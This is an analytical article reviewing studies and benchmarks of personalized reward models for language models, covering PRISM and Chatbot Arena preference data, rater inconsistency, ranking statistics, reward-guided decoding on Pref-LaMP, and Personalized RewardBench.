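In 40 cases, different participants typed the same prompt and got identical answers. The highest and lowest ratings in each case differed by 35.4 points on average. For example, three people who asked whether God exists got the one-word answer "yes" and rated it 71, 17 and 17. In 44 other cases, one participant got identical answers from two or more models and rated them only 5.8 points apart on average.

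The contrast suggests large personal differences, but it probably exaggerates them. One person usually saw the identical answers together on the same screen, so the small gap between their ratings doesn't show that they would give the same rating a week later. People also use sliders differently. Eight participants who typed "hello" rated the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" from 21 to 100, a range that is hard to explain by taste alone.

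Comparing two answers removes much of the slider problem, since a strict rater and a generous one can still agree on which answer is better. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) turned PRISM's ratings into comparisons between every two answers in the same turn, dropping pairs whose ratings differed by less than 10 percent.

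Suppose a participant rates four answers 80, 72, 40 and 35. These form six pairs, and removing the two pairs with close ratings leaves four, each comparing one of the top two answers with one of the bottom two. If the bottom two were refusals to discuss the subject, all four pairs reflect the same dislike of refusals, so they provide much less information about the participant's preferences than four separate choices would.

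Ryan and colleagues then kept only prompts that GPT-4o mini classified as suitable for personalization, pairs on which five AI judges disagreed, and users with at least five pairs. In the resulting benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, the median PRISM user has 22 pairs from 14 prompts, and the median Chatbot Arena user has seven pairs. *P-GenRM* (2026), which proposes a personalized reward model, uses the same benchmark.

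It's hard to tell from a few pairs why someone made a choice. If Ana picks the five-step list for fixing her tap, it may be because she likes lists or because it was the only answer that mentioned the right washer. Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of preference attribution.

Some results labelled "PRISM" don't involve the participants' choices. In one experiment, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* took the profiles and prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o play the participants, producing about 110,000 simulated preferences.

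### Different people ask different questions

Letting people write their own prompts makes their choices realistic, but differences in topic can then look like differences in taste. Kirk and colleagues give the example that if men asked about aliens more often, and GPT-4 were weak on that subject, men would seem to like GPT-4 less even if everybody had the same taste in answers. Topic did affect the models' rankings in PRISM. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects and badly in those with no set theme, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

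Demographic groups discussed many of the same topics. Women and non-binary people asked more about gender than men did, and older people asked more about travel than the youngest did. But participants' demographics and the type of conversation together explained only about 3 percent of the variation in whether a prompt fell under a given topic. Individuals' interests can still differ for reasons that demographics don't capture.

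A prompt's topic can also help a model satisfy people it knows nothing about. In their later PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues note that a model trained on pooled choices can learn which answers suit which prompts. If people who ask about prayer tend to want a respectful tone, the model can use that tone for every question about prayer. Information about the individual then helps only when people want different answers to the same question.

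### Separate rankings for 115 Arena users

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the platform's own paper, reports that more than 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes by January 2024. That is fewer than three votes per user, enough to rank models for the public as a whole but not for one person.

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) took a public dataset of 13,383 users and selected the 115 who had cast at least 25 votes. These users wrote an average of 59 different prompts each. The researchers ranked 20 models separately for each user, then correlated each user's ranking with the overall one, leaving out models the user had never judged.

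They did this in two ways. Elo, a system from chess, starts every model at 1000 and updates the ratings after each vote. If model a has rating Rₐ and model b has rating R_b, the expected score for a is

Eₐ = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − Rₐ)/400))

When model a beats model b, a's rating rises by 32 × (1 − Eₐ) and b's falls by the same amount. After a first vote between two new models, the winner has a rating of 1016 and the loser 984.

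The Bradley–Terry method gives each model a strength β and assumes that

P(a beats b) = βₐ / (βₐ + β_b)

It then finds the strengths that make the user's full set of votes most likely. With few votes, the results can be extreme. If a user saw a model only once and it won, the best fit gives that model infinite strength, unless the software limits the estimate.

Individual users' rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.43 under Elo and 0.04 under Bradley–Terry. Under Bradley–Terry, 57 percent of users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most people. They suspect that Elo understates the disagreement because it smooths individual rankings towards the aggregate.

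That explanation doesn't fit how Elo works here. Each user's ratings start out equal and depend only on that user's votes, so other people's rankings don't affect them. If these users' tastes were unrelated to everyone else's, the Elo correlation should have been near zero too. The 0.04 is probably due more to unstable estimates than to unusual tastes.

Even the 0.43 may be largely noise. Suppose all users share exactly the same tastes, and the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, so that a fairly good model wins 65 percent of its battles and a fairly weak one 35 percent. If a user sees each model n times, the expected correlation between that user's win rates and the true ones is roughly

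0.15 / √(0.15² + 0.25/n)

With 25 votes spread over 20 models, each model appears 2.5 times on average and the correlation is 0.43. With 59 votes, the correlation is 0.59. The 15 points are an assumption. Ties would reduce the noise, and uneven opponents would add to it. Still, people with identical tastes could easily produce correlations not far above those observed.

PRISM also shows that a stable ranking needs many comparisons. Random samples of 100 participants supplied about 2,800 comparisons among 21 models, yet the results were so noisy that almost any of the top ten models could rank well.

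Gârbacea and colleagues report confidence intervals and significance tests, which show that the average correlations are precise. They don't report testing how much the small number of votes per user could lower those averages, or mention the problem among the study's limitations. One way to test this is to redraw each user's votes at random from the whole pool, as Romanova and colleagues did with their news results. If the redrawn rankings also correlated with the overall one at 0.43, the real users' correlation would be no evidence of individual taste. Another way is to split each real user's votes in half and check whether the halves agree more with each other than with other people's votes.

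The researchers' best evidence for real differences between users is a model that predicts a user's rankings from the topics and style of their prompts. For Elo, its error was 35 percent smaller than the error from predicting the average ranking for everyone. But the test covered only 18 users, and the researchers had chosen the model's design by its performance on the same 18. Any real improvement would also partly reflect which chatbots are good at which topics.

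Some of the disagreement on Chatbot Arena is systematic. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) found that voters agree far more when the votes are grouped by language. But this may be a difference in quality that all Japanese speakers would notice, since a model can write well in English and badly in Japanese. The same paper reports that the overall ranking predicts a winner with at least 70 percent confidence for only 10.3 percent of votes. That figure is low partly because the site deliberately matched models of similar strength, at least when *Chatbot Arena* described it in 2024.

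### When users disagree more

Personalization can help only if people want different things. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) measures disagreement in three datasets and compares eight ways of learning preferences on them. P-SOUPS contains simulated users with opposite preferences for expertise, informativeness and style. TL;DR, a Reddit dataset, contains five human annotators' choices between summaries. The paper also uses eight reward models from PersonalLLM as users.

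| Dataset | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs on which at least 30% of users depart from the majority | Each user's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit summaries | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

Personalization helped most on P-SOUPS, where the accuracy of different methods varied by up to 36 percent. On the Reddit summaries, nearly all methods did about equally well, including the one that didn't consider which user was choosing. The most accurate method on all three datasets learned a representation of each user together with preferences that users share. It beat separate reward models for each user by up to 6 percent.

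Dong and colleagues attribute this to low disagreement among the annotators. But personalization helped less on the Reddit data than on PersonalLLM, even though the Reddit data has more pairs with substantial disagreement (27 percent against 16). One possible reason is that some of the human disagreement is random. If five people share the same preferences but each makes the wrong choice 10 percent of the time, they will disagree on 41 percent of pairs (1 − 0.9⁵ − 0.1⁵). They would split three to two on only 8 percent, so the annotators either had some real differences in preference or made more errors on close pairs.

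The paper defines the room for personalization as the gap between the accuracy of a model that ignores the user and the consistency of the user's own choices. That consistency is unknown for the Reddit annotators, the only real people in the study, because the data has no repeated judgments.

An average can also hide the people who gain most from personalization. One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority only 33 percent of the time, and a reward model trained on everyone's choices did not capture this user's preferences. A separate model trained for that user did, while the most accurate method overall did so only partly. For new users, one method came close to the accuracy of individually trained models after 30 to 300 pairs, but the median PRISM user in PersonalRewardBench has only 22.

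Personalization also had side effects. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that could already recognize safe and well-reasoned answers and trained it further on individual users' preferences. On P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, it became better at predicting those preferences but worse at judging safety and reasoning, with losses of up to 20 percent. On the Reddit summaries, neither changed much. These losses are in how the model scores answers, so they don't directly show that a chatbot would write unsafe ones. Any narrow training can make a model forget earlier skills, so a comparison with a model trained on the same number of choices pooled across users would show how much of the loss comes from personalization itself.

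### Asking the same people again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) measured how consistent people are. Participants listed facts about themselves from their ChatGPT history and recent life. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then answered questions the participants had recently asked, once with access to relevant facts and once without. Participants didn't know which answer was which and were told to choose the one they would "prefer to receive as a user". After quality checks, 821 judgments from 87 people remained.

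Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer that used their personal information 38.7 percent of the time and the other answer 41.9 percent of the time; the rest were ties. When the models were told to use the information aggressively, the figures were 34.6 and 49.3 percent. The researchers had selected pairs in which personal information made a substantial difference, so the results may not hold for everyday questions. On the pairs with a clear preference, participants chose the personalized answer 45.0 percent of the time, while GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, chose it 67.2 percent of the time, even though it had access to the same personal facts.

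Ten participants judged some of their pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices:

| Original choice | Same answer preferred again | Agreement | Highest score a model could expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 74–85% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 59–71% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 68–80% |

The last column follows from a simple model of inconsistency. Suppose a person picks their usual favourite with probability p each time, independently of the previous choice. The two choices then match with probability

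p² + (1 − p)²

A model that always predicts a person's usual favourite is right with probability p. For strong preferences, people agree with themselves 73.9 percent of the time, which gives p = 0.85, so a model could be right 85 percent of the time. As with the repeated film ratings, a perfect model would match people's choices more often than people repeat them.

That calculation assumes that all pairs are equally difficult. At the other extreme, people might be certain about 48 percent of pairs and choose at random for the rest. Agreement would still be 74 percent, but that would also be the most any model could achieve. The true limit should lie between the two estimates.

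The study's reward model predicted strong preferences correctly 72.8 percent of the time for people it had not seen in training. The paper describes this as approaching the participants' consistency, but the model could be anywhere from 1 to 12 points below that limit. The limit is also uncertain, because forty-six judgments leave a margin of error of more than ten points either way, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. People who remembered their first answers would raise the agreement, while a second answer of "about the same" lowers it because it counts as a mismatch.

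### Quality, noise and taste

That reward model weighted each feature of an answer the same way for every participant. Its strongest predictors were the number of headings and the length of the answer, and it reached 67.0 percent accuracy using only features unrelated to personal information. Many of the participants' own choices therefore reflected preferences they shared with others.

Some choices hardly involve taste. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows a pair of PRISM responses to a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model names Jacob Zuma, who had left office years earlier, and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa. The participant preferred the correct answer, as almost anyone would. Such choices help explain why reward models that ignore the user do about as well on PRISM as personalized ones.

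To identify the personal part, several people have to judge the same pair more than once. If Ana and her neighbour each compare the five-step list with the essay on plumbing, and do so again a week later, the results might look like this:

| Ana's two choices | Her neighbour's two choices | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| List, list | List, list | The list is better for most people |
| List, essay | Essay, list | Neither has a stable preference |
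| List, list | Essay, essay | Their tastes differ |

A single pair is weak evidence, because two people choosing at random would produce a stable difference like the one in the last row one time in eight. Over many pairs, researchers can compare how often people repeat their own choices with how often they match someone else's. If those figures are 74 and 60 percent, the 14-point gap reflects personal taste. The disagreement is just noise if both are 74 percent. A user's history can help predict these differences only if they carry over to new prompts.

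*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between collecting votes from new people on new tasks and repeating comparisons for the same person and task. The repeats are what reveal how likely that person is to prefer one model. Almost all prompts in PRISM and Chatbot Arena are new, so these datasets contain hardly any repeats.

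PersonalRewardBench's filter is a partial substitute. It removes pairs on which AI judges agree, which should eliminate most cases like the South African president. But AI judges also disagree when two answers are almost equally good, and people's choices between such answers are probably the least stable. The remaining pairs may therefore contain more noise as well as more personal taste.

A direct test needn't be large. If 50 people each judged the same 40 pairs twice, they would make 4,000 judgments, about 6 percent of the number of ratings in PRISM. The test would be somewhat less realistic, since most of them would be judging answers to questions they hadn't asked.

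## Pref-LaMP: ranking responses and writing them

Researchers also use people's choices between answers to train personalized reward models, which are meant to help a language model write what each user will like. But the usual test of such a reward model doesn't involve any writing. Researchers hold back some of the user's choices and count how often the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score. If user u preferred response yᵢ⁺ to response yᵢ⁻ for prompt xᵢ, and there are n such pairs, then

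reward-model accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[ rᵤ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) > rᵤ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) ]

where rᵤ is the score for user u, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* describes the standard set-up, in which the reward model is then used either to train the language model or to pick the best of several responses the language model has written. A reward model that orders pairs more accurately should therefore lead to better responses. It can fail to do so if the test pairs differ more obviously than the responses it has to choose from. It can also fail because searching for the highest score tends to find responses that the reward model scores too highly.

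### Steering a model one token at a time

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether better ordering does lead to better writing. They consider it too expensive to train a separate language model for every user, and too slow to generate many responses and pick one. Instead they use reward-guided decoding, an approach that *PAD* (2024) had already applied to personalization. Everyone shares the same language model, which writes one token at a time. At each step the software takes the model's most likely next tokens and picks the token v with the highest

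score(v) = log π(v | x, y so far) + λ × rᵤ(v | x, y so far)

where π is the language model's probability for the token and λ sets how much the user's reward counts.

Suppose Ana, who likes lists, asks about her leaking tap. The model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Plumbing" as the opening word and 0.3 to "First", and her reward model gives these words 0.1 and 0.8. Each word's score is the natural log of its probability plus λ times its reward. With λ = 1, "First" scores −0.40 and beats "Plumbing" at −0.59, but with λ = 0.5, "Plumbing" wins with −0.64 against −0.80. The same reward model can change the answer or leave it as it was, depending on λ.

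Policy accuracy repeats the test on held-out pairs, but with the score that guides the writing:

policy accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[ s(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) > s(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) ]

where s adds up score(v) over all the tokens in a response. The two accuracies can differ because reward models usually learn from complete responses, while guided decoding needs a score for every unfinished one. Policy accuracy still only concerns existing responses, so a method can do well on it and write badly.

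### Where personalization helped and where it didn't

Rezk and colleagues compared several personalized reward models with global ones, which give everybody the same scores. These are some of their results on PRISM, with people's real ratings and users the models hadn't seen in training:

| Method | Reward-model accuracy, one pair per user (%) | Reward-model accuracy, full test set (%) | Policy accuracy with a 7B model (%) |
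|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 77.9 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| PReF | 74.3 | 62.7 | 59.2 |
| PAL | 70.7 | 62.5 | – |
| VPL | 68.4 | 60.3 | 63.8 |
| LoRe | 66.0 | 56.5 | 57.6 |

PReF is the method from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and 7B means seven billion parameters. The main results use one pair from each of 139 users because policy accuracy takes a lot of computation. The global model ranks only five more of those pairs correctly than PReF does, so its lead could easily be chance. Its lead on the full test set is smaller but rests on more data. All the scores are lower there, so the 139 pairs were probably easier. They may have come from the opening turns, where the responses come from different models.

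Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's reward into a part that everyone shares and an adjustment for that user. They fitted both to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries. On both datasets, a user's own reward predicted that user's held-out choices no better than another user's reward did. On Community Alignment, removing all the adjustments changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

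This could mean that the method can't detect personal preferences, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on artificial ones. They altered the PRISM data so that two groups of users had opposite preferences. The method then predicted choices with 88 percent accuracy using each user's own reward and 57 percent using a shared one. The artificial preference was strong, at half the size of a typical difference between two answers, so the method could still have missed weaker ones.

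Both teams also report that a data preparation error affected *LoRe*'s published results on PRISM. This weakens the rough comparison those results allowed between simulated and real users.

Personalization did work on Reddit summaries with two contrasting style preferences. LoRe's reward model was 82.6 percent accurate, and its policy accuracy was about 81 percent with all three sizes of language model. Policy accuracy was about 60 percent for the global model and 62 to 65 percent for the language model without any reward. Guided decoding can therefore transfer what a reward model has learned about a user to the policy, at least when the preference is simple and each new user supplies about 100 choices, compared with about 15 in PRISM.

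Most of the other personalized methods did worse than the language model without a reward. One that trains a small network for each user had a reward-model accuracy of 76.8 percent but a policy accuracy of 50 to 55 percent. If the experiments followed the published formulas, comparing the guided methods with the model without a reward is slightly unfair, because that model's score is an average per token, while the guided score is a sum, and a sum tends to count against longer responses.

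Rezk and colleagues compare how the two accuracies rank methods using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of methods that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. It was 0.08 to 0.31 on the summaries and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. A τ of 0.08 means that 54 percent of pairs are in the same order. Only eight methods have both scores on each dataset, and for two unrelated rankings of eight methods, τ has a standard deviation of about 0.29, so these results are compatible with either no relation or a moderate one.

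### Writing titles

To test the writing itself, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from LaMP's title task. Each abstract comes with the title its author used, the "chosen" response, and a "rejected" title. A reward model can therefore be tested on the pair, and a language model can write a new title for comparison with the author's. There are 126 test users with about 49 pairs each. These are results with the 7B model, with ROUGE-1 on a scale from 0 to 100:

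| Method | Reward-model accuracy (%) | Policy accuracy (%) | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global reward | 85.0 | 69.1 | 46.0 |
| Global reward, averaged over tokens | 84.7 | 78.4 | 38.9 |
| LoRe | 65.6 | 71.0 | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5 | 70.0 | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6 | 67.8 | 37.6 |
| No reward or examples | – | – | 45.5 |
| Random examples from the user | – | 74.7 | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples from the user | – | – | 48.9 |

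The global reward model was almost 20 points more accurate than LoRe, but the titles generated with the two scored the same. The reward model with the best policy accuracy produced some of the worst titles. Across all the methods and four sizes of language model, τ with ROUGE-1 was between −0.15 and −0.11 for reward-model accuracy and between −0.16 and −0.02 for policy accuracy, so neither measure would have helped a developer choose a method.

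Rezk and colleagues suggest that one badly scored token can make the rest of a response worse, even if the scores are right on average. The weight λ could also explain some of the results. For Pref-LaMP, Rezk and colleagues set λ for each reward model using a combination of policy accuracy, fluency and ROUGE-1 itself. This favours a low weight for any reward model that damages the text, so an inaccurate one may hardly affect the titles. That would explain why three reward models with accuracies from 51 to 85 percent scored within 0.2 points of each other. It wouldn't explain the two low scores, though VPL's varied enormously between training runs.

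At 7B, showing the language model some of the user's past examples worked better than using any reward model. The examples most relevant to the new abstract gave a score of 48.9, about three points higher than the best reward-guided method. Retrieved examples did better from 3B upwards, but with the 0.5B and 1.5B models, guided decoding scored about 1.5 points higher.

Random examples of the user's work raised the score from 45.5 to 47.4, more than half of the improvement over using no examples. These examples may show the model how the user words titles, or just what a title in that field looks like. Testing with another researcher's examples, as in the wrong-user controls on LaMP, would help distinguish these two explanations.

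### Reward models that grade their own output

Another common test compares guided responses with unguided ones and counts a win whenever the reward model scores the guided one higher. The test is circular if the same reward model guided the decoding. Guided decoding selects tokens with a high reward, so a high reward afterwards shows only that the search worked.

In 99.9 percent of cases on Pref-LaMP, the global reward model gave the higher score to the title it had guided. GenARM, a reward model designed to score individual tokens, did the same in at least 99.8 percent of cases at every model size. Yet at 7B, GenARM's titles had a slightly lower ROUGE-1 than unguided ones (45.2 against 45.5).

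LoRe's figure was 73.7 percent with the 7B model, although its titles had the same ROUGE-1 as the global model's. A developer who relied on these win rates would think the global model was much better. Across all methods, τ between win rate and ROUGE-1 ranged from −0.19 to −0.03.

### What Pref-LaMP's pairs test

Each rejected title in Pref-LaMP comes from another paper with a similar abstract. Rezk and colleagues first tried titles written by a language model, but a simple classifier could pick those out by signs of machine writing.

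Human-written titles remove that clue but seem to introduce another. Suppose an abstract describes a way to detect sarcasm in tweets, and the two titles are "Sarcasm Detection in Short Messages" and "Finding Irony in Product Reviews". Someone who has never heard of the author can choose correctly by checking which title fits the abstract.

That is an inference from the published construction, but the results fit it. The global reward model is right 85 percent of the time without knowing who the author is. It can't be relying much on general quality either, because researchers used both titles on real papers. Most of the personalized reward models are right less than 70 percent of the time, so fitting them to individual authors seems to have lowered their accuracy. Hiding the abstract would be a simple check. If accuracy then fell to about 50 percent, the reward model must have been matching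 titles to abstracts.

If so, the failure to predict ROUGE-1 is less surprising. Almost any title that a language model writes for an abstract will fit it, so being able to spot titles from other papers doesn't help in choosing between them. The experiment would then show that skill at matching titles to abstracts doesn't improve the titles, which leaves open whether a reward model that had learned an author's taste could improve them. ROUGE-1 is also a weak measure of what the author would like.

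Pairs in which both titles fit the abstract would be better, but one global rule could still in principle get them all right, because each pair in Pref-LaMP has a single judge. Eldagla and colleagues avoided this problem in a synthetic dataset by having all users judge the same responses. Users disagreed on 37 percent of the pairs. On this dataset, one shared reward was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for users' own rewards.

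### Choosing among a model's own drafts

Guided decoding is a demanding use of a reward model. With best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N complete responses and the reward model picks one, so it never has to score an unfinished response. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, tried this on five tasks from LaMP and LongLaMP, including paper titles. They treat ROUGE as the true quality of a response and show that the expected quality of the chosen one is roughly

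U(N) ≈ μ + ρ × σ × c × √(ln N)

where μ is the average quality of the candidates, σ is their spread, c is a constant, and ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true quality. A perfect reward model has a ρ of 1. One with a ρ of 0.25 gets a quarter of the possible improvement, and one with a negative ρ does worse as the number of candidates grows.

On paper titles, a global reward model did no better than picking at random. Its scores correlated negatively with ROUGE for 46 percent of abstracts, as did those of ordinary reward models trained for each user for 37 percent. Zhang and He then trained reward models that also estimate how uncertain each score is, so that unpredictable examples have less influence on training. With 30 candidates, these achieved 51 to 84 percent of the possible improvement, depending on the task. A personal reward model can improve what a user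 receives, if ROUGE is an acceptable measure of improvement. The test covered 30 users for each LaMP task and 20 for each LongLaMP task, all with unusually long histories.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) found a similar gap on nine datasets, including LaMP and LaMP-QA. With 64 candidates, the best of four general-purpose reward models achieved at most 23 percent of the possible improvement, and less than 12 percent on eight of the datasets. A much smaller model did better on all nine after training on the language model's own candidates, labelled by their overlap with the user's text. An eight-billion-parameter reward model trained the same way did better still. This suggests that a reward model's training data matters more than its size.

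Both studies probably exaggerate the possible improvement. The perfect selector has access to the user's text, so it can choose a candidate for a chance match in wording that nobody could predict from knowing the user. Both studies also train and mainly test on word overlap. The small model from *Rethinking Personalized Generation* also led on BLEU, but that is another overlap score.

### Personalized RewardBench

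In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to build pairs of responses that differ only in how well they suit the user. Personalized RewardBench is separate from PersonalRewardBench, the filtered set of PRISM and Chatbot Arena choices. It has 2,830 pairs, one for each test question in LaMP-QA. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in each pair, given the asker's earlier posts and a checklist of points the asker wanted covered. For the rejected response, it was told to avoid those points. Both responses had to stay within 100 words.

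Five annotators rated the responses from 1 to 5, and responses with problems went back for rewriting. The ranges below cover the averages for the benchmark's three subject areas:

| Response | Factuality | Relevance | Helpfulness | Coverage of the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 4.94–4.99 | 4.97–4.99 | 4.89–4.97 | 4.84–4.93 |
| Rejected | 4.55–4.72 | 4.50–4.63 | 4.30–4.55 | 1.44–1.49 |

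The difference on the checklist is by far the largest, so the construction worked as Ma and colleagues intended. It also controls quality much better than pairing a strong model's answer with a weak one's. But the chosen responses were 0.4 to 0.7 points more helpful, so general quality is not quite equivalent, although Ma and colleagues describe it that way. This gives a reward model some chance of picking the chosen responses without considering the user. As with LaMP-QA's own checks, the annotators were not the people who asked the questions.

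In the example pair from Ma and colleagues, a student asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" One checklist item is communication with the supervisor. The chosen response recommends talking openly with the supervisor and changing direction. The rejected response suggests making the research more interesting but doesn't address whether to tell the supervisor. Most people would choose the first response because it answers the question.

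The main test gives reward models no information about the user. Ma and colleagues left it out because ordinary reward models aren't trained to use it, and adding the user's earlier posts did make those models less accurate. Without the posts, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 72 to 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the responses, which may have helped it choose between them. Given the checklists, it was right 98 to 99 percent of the time.

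Ma and colleagues attribute the accuracy above 50 percent to overlap between what individuals want and what most people want. They argue that the remaining gap of more than 20 points reflects personal preferences. But a checklist item, such as which languages a toddler hears at home, can be unpredictable without being a matter of taste. A model that predicts the checklist from the user's history restored the lost accuracy and often improved on the results without history. This is better evidence that the benchmark can reward knowledge of the user.

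They also checked for shortcuts in style. Paraphrasing all the responses barely changed the reward models' accuracy. However, classifiers given only function words, or only features such as length and punctuation, were right 61 to 65 percent of the time after training on part of the benchmark. Several reward models scored in that range or lower.

### Predicting results from six models

Personalized RewardBench goes further than most benchmarks by checking whether its scores predict better writing. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to improve the answers of a small language model in two ways. One was to pick the best of 16 answers, and the other was PPO, a method that trains the language model to get higher rewards. An AI judge then scored the answers against the checklists. The six reward models ranked as follows, with 1 as the best:

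| Reward model | Personalized RewardBench | Best of 16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork 8B | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork 1B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork 3B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The benchmark identified the best reward model but put the second-best one last. Two of the measures that Ma and colleagues report give very different impressions of this result. Spearman's ρ compares the rankings across all n models:

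ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For best-of-16, the squared differences add up to 26, which gives 0.257. For PPO they add up to 22, which gives 0.371. Identical rankings would give 1 and unrelated ones would average 0.

The other measure is NDCG, a version of the score that PersonaMem-v3 uses for ranked posts. Each model gets 2ᵏ − 1 points, where k runs from 6 for the model with the best final results to 1 for the worst, so the best gets 63 points and the worst gets 1. NDCG divides each model's points by log₂(benchmark position + 1), adds up the results, and divides the total by that of a perfect ranking. The result was 0.918 for best-of-16 and 0.927 for PPO.

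These values are less close to perfect than they sound, because the best model has more points than all the others combined. By this formula, any ranking of six models that puts the best one first scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order. A random ranking averages 0.70 and has a one in six chance of putting the best model first. The PRISM and Chatbot Arena sets that Ma and colleagues used for comparison scored between 0.66 and 0.70, so they did no better than chance.

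Ma and colleagues defend the rankings on the grounds that each accuracy rests on roughly a thousand pairs per subject area. That makes each model's accuracy fairly precise, but there are still only six models. With so few, ρ between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.45, and it would have to reach about 0.89 to pass a conventional significance test. Removing a single model can also change ρ a lot. Without InternLM2 1.8B, it would be 0.70 for best-of-16 and 0.90 for PPO. The data are therefore compatible with both a useless benchmark and a very good one, and testing twenty or thirty reward models would be more informative than adding pairs.

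The comparison also favours the new benchmark because its pairs and the final scores both depend on LaMP-QA's checklists, while the PRISM and Chatbot Arena sets record people's choices. Measures can agree because they share a method, as Campbell and Fiske warned. The judge agreed with the annotators on 97.5 percent of the benchmark's pairs, but the responses in those pairs differ far more in checklist coverage than 16 answers from one small model are likely to.

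For the PPO experiments, Ma and colleagues set to zero the penalty that developers usually add to keep a language model close to its original behaviour. Training with two of the six reward models then made the answers worse than before. With InternLM2 20B, the score on arts questions fell from 0.123 to 0.007. The ranking may therefore depend largely on how hard each reward model is to exploit, which matters in practice but isn't the same as how well it identifies what a user wants.

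Neither Pref-LaMP nor Personalized RewardBench had users judge the responses that the reward models helped to produce. Even the reward models trained on human judgments in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with people's ratings of personalized responses.

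## When people judge personalized responses

The human ratings behind that correlation of 0.3 come from *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), which divides personalization into three stages. A model extracts facts about the user from past conversations, decides which of them matter for a new prompt, and uses those in its response. The same three people, recruited online, checked the results of every stage and made almost 19,000 judgments.

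### Extracting facts from conversations

The real conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. The researchers compared 47 of its users with 30 invented users from PrefEval and two other synthetic datasets. Llama 3.3 70B read the conversations and listed facts about each user, for example that the user is a developer who knows a certain programming tool. The annotators marked each of 1,983 facts as sensible, uncertain or wrong. They had doubts about an additional 22 percent of the facts when the conversations were real.

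Synthetic conversations are probably easier because their designers usually start with a preference and write a conversation that reveals it. Real users mostly want help with something and say little about themselves. GPT-5.4 sorted the doubtful facts by likely problem and classified 54 percent as cases where Llama had generalized too far, such as concluding from a single translation request that a user was learning French. In another 16 percent, Llama had mistaken the content of a task for facts about the user. For example, it attributed five years of marketing experience to one user based on a fictional cover letter.

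Many of these errors are easy to fix. In a small test on 250 facts, the researchers trained a classifier on the annotators' judgments, used it to flag unsupported facts, and had the extraction model revise those. The share of facts that people accepted rose from 58 to more than 90 percent.

### Deciding which facts matter

The researchers next paired the WildChat users' facts with 41 prompts from a separate dataset. The annotators and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labeled nearly 4,000 pairs by whether the fact should affect the response. The annotators each marked about 20 percent of the pairs as ones where it should, and the models marked between 40 and 60 percent.

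One prompt, which asks about the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory, is paired with the fact that the user is creative. Qwen3-4B, a small model, classified this fact as relevant because a creative person might enjoy examples from composing. After training on the annotators' decisions, its output stated that a basic definition should be the same for everyone.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

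κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ averaged 0.426 between annotators, 0.597 between models, and 0.300 between annotators and models. But κ is bound to be low when one side marks far more facts as relevant than the other. Suppose a person marks 20 percent of the facts as relevant and a model marks 50 percent, including every fact the person marked. They agree on 70 percent of the facts and would agree on 50 percent by chance, so κ is 0.40, the highest value possible with those rates.

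The models' low agreement with people may reflect a lower threshold for selecting facts more than different ideas about which facts matter most. On the test prompts, the five models selected 82 to 98 percent of the facts that most annotators had marked, but only 27 to 37 percent of all the facts they selected had been marked by a majority of annotators.

Part of the gap may come from the instructions, which were to answer yes if the fact would change the response in any way, even in its tone or choice of examples. The models may have applied this literally while the annotators used common sense.

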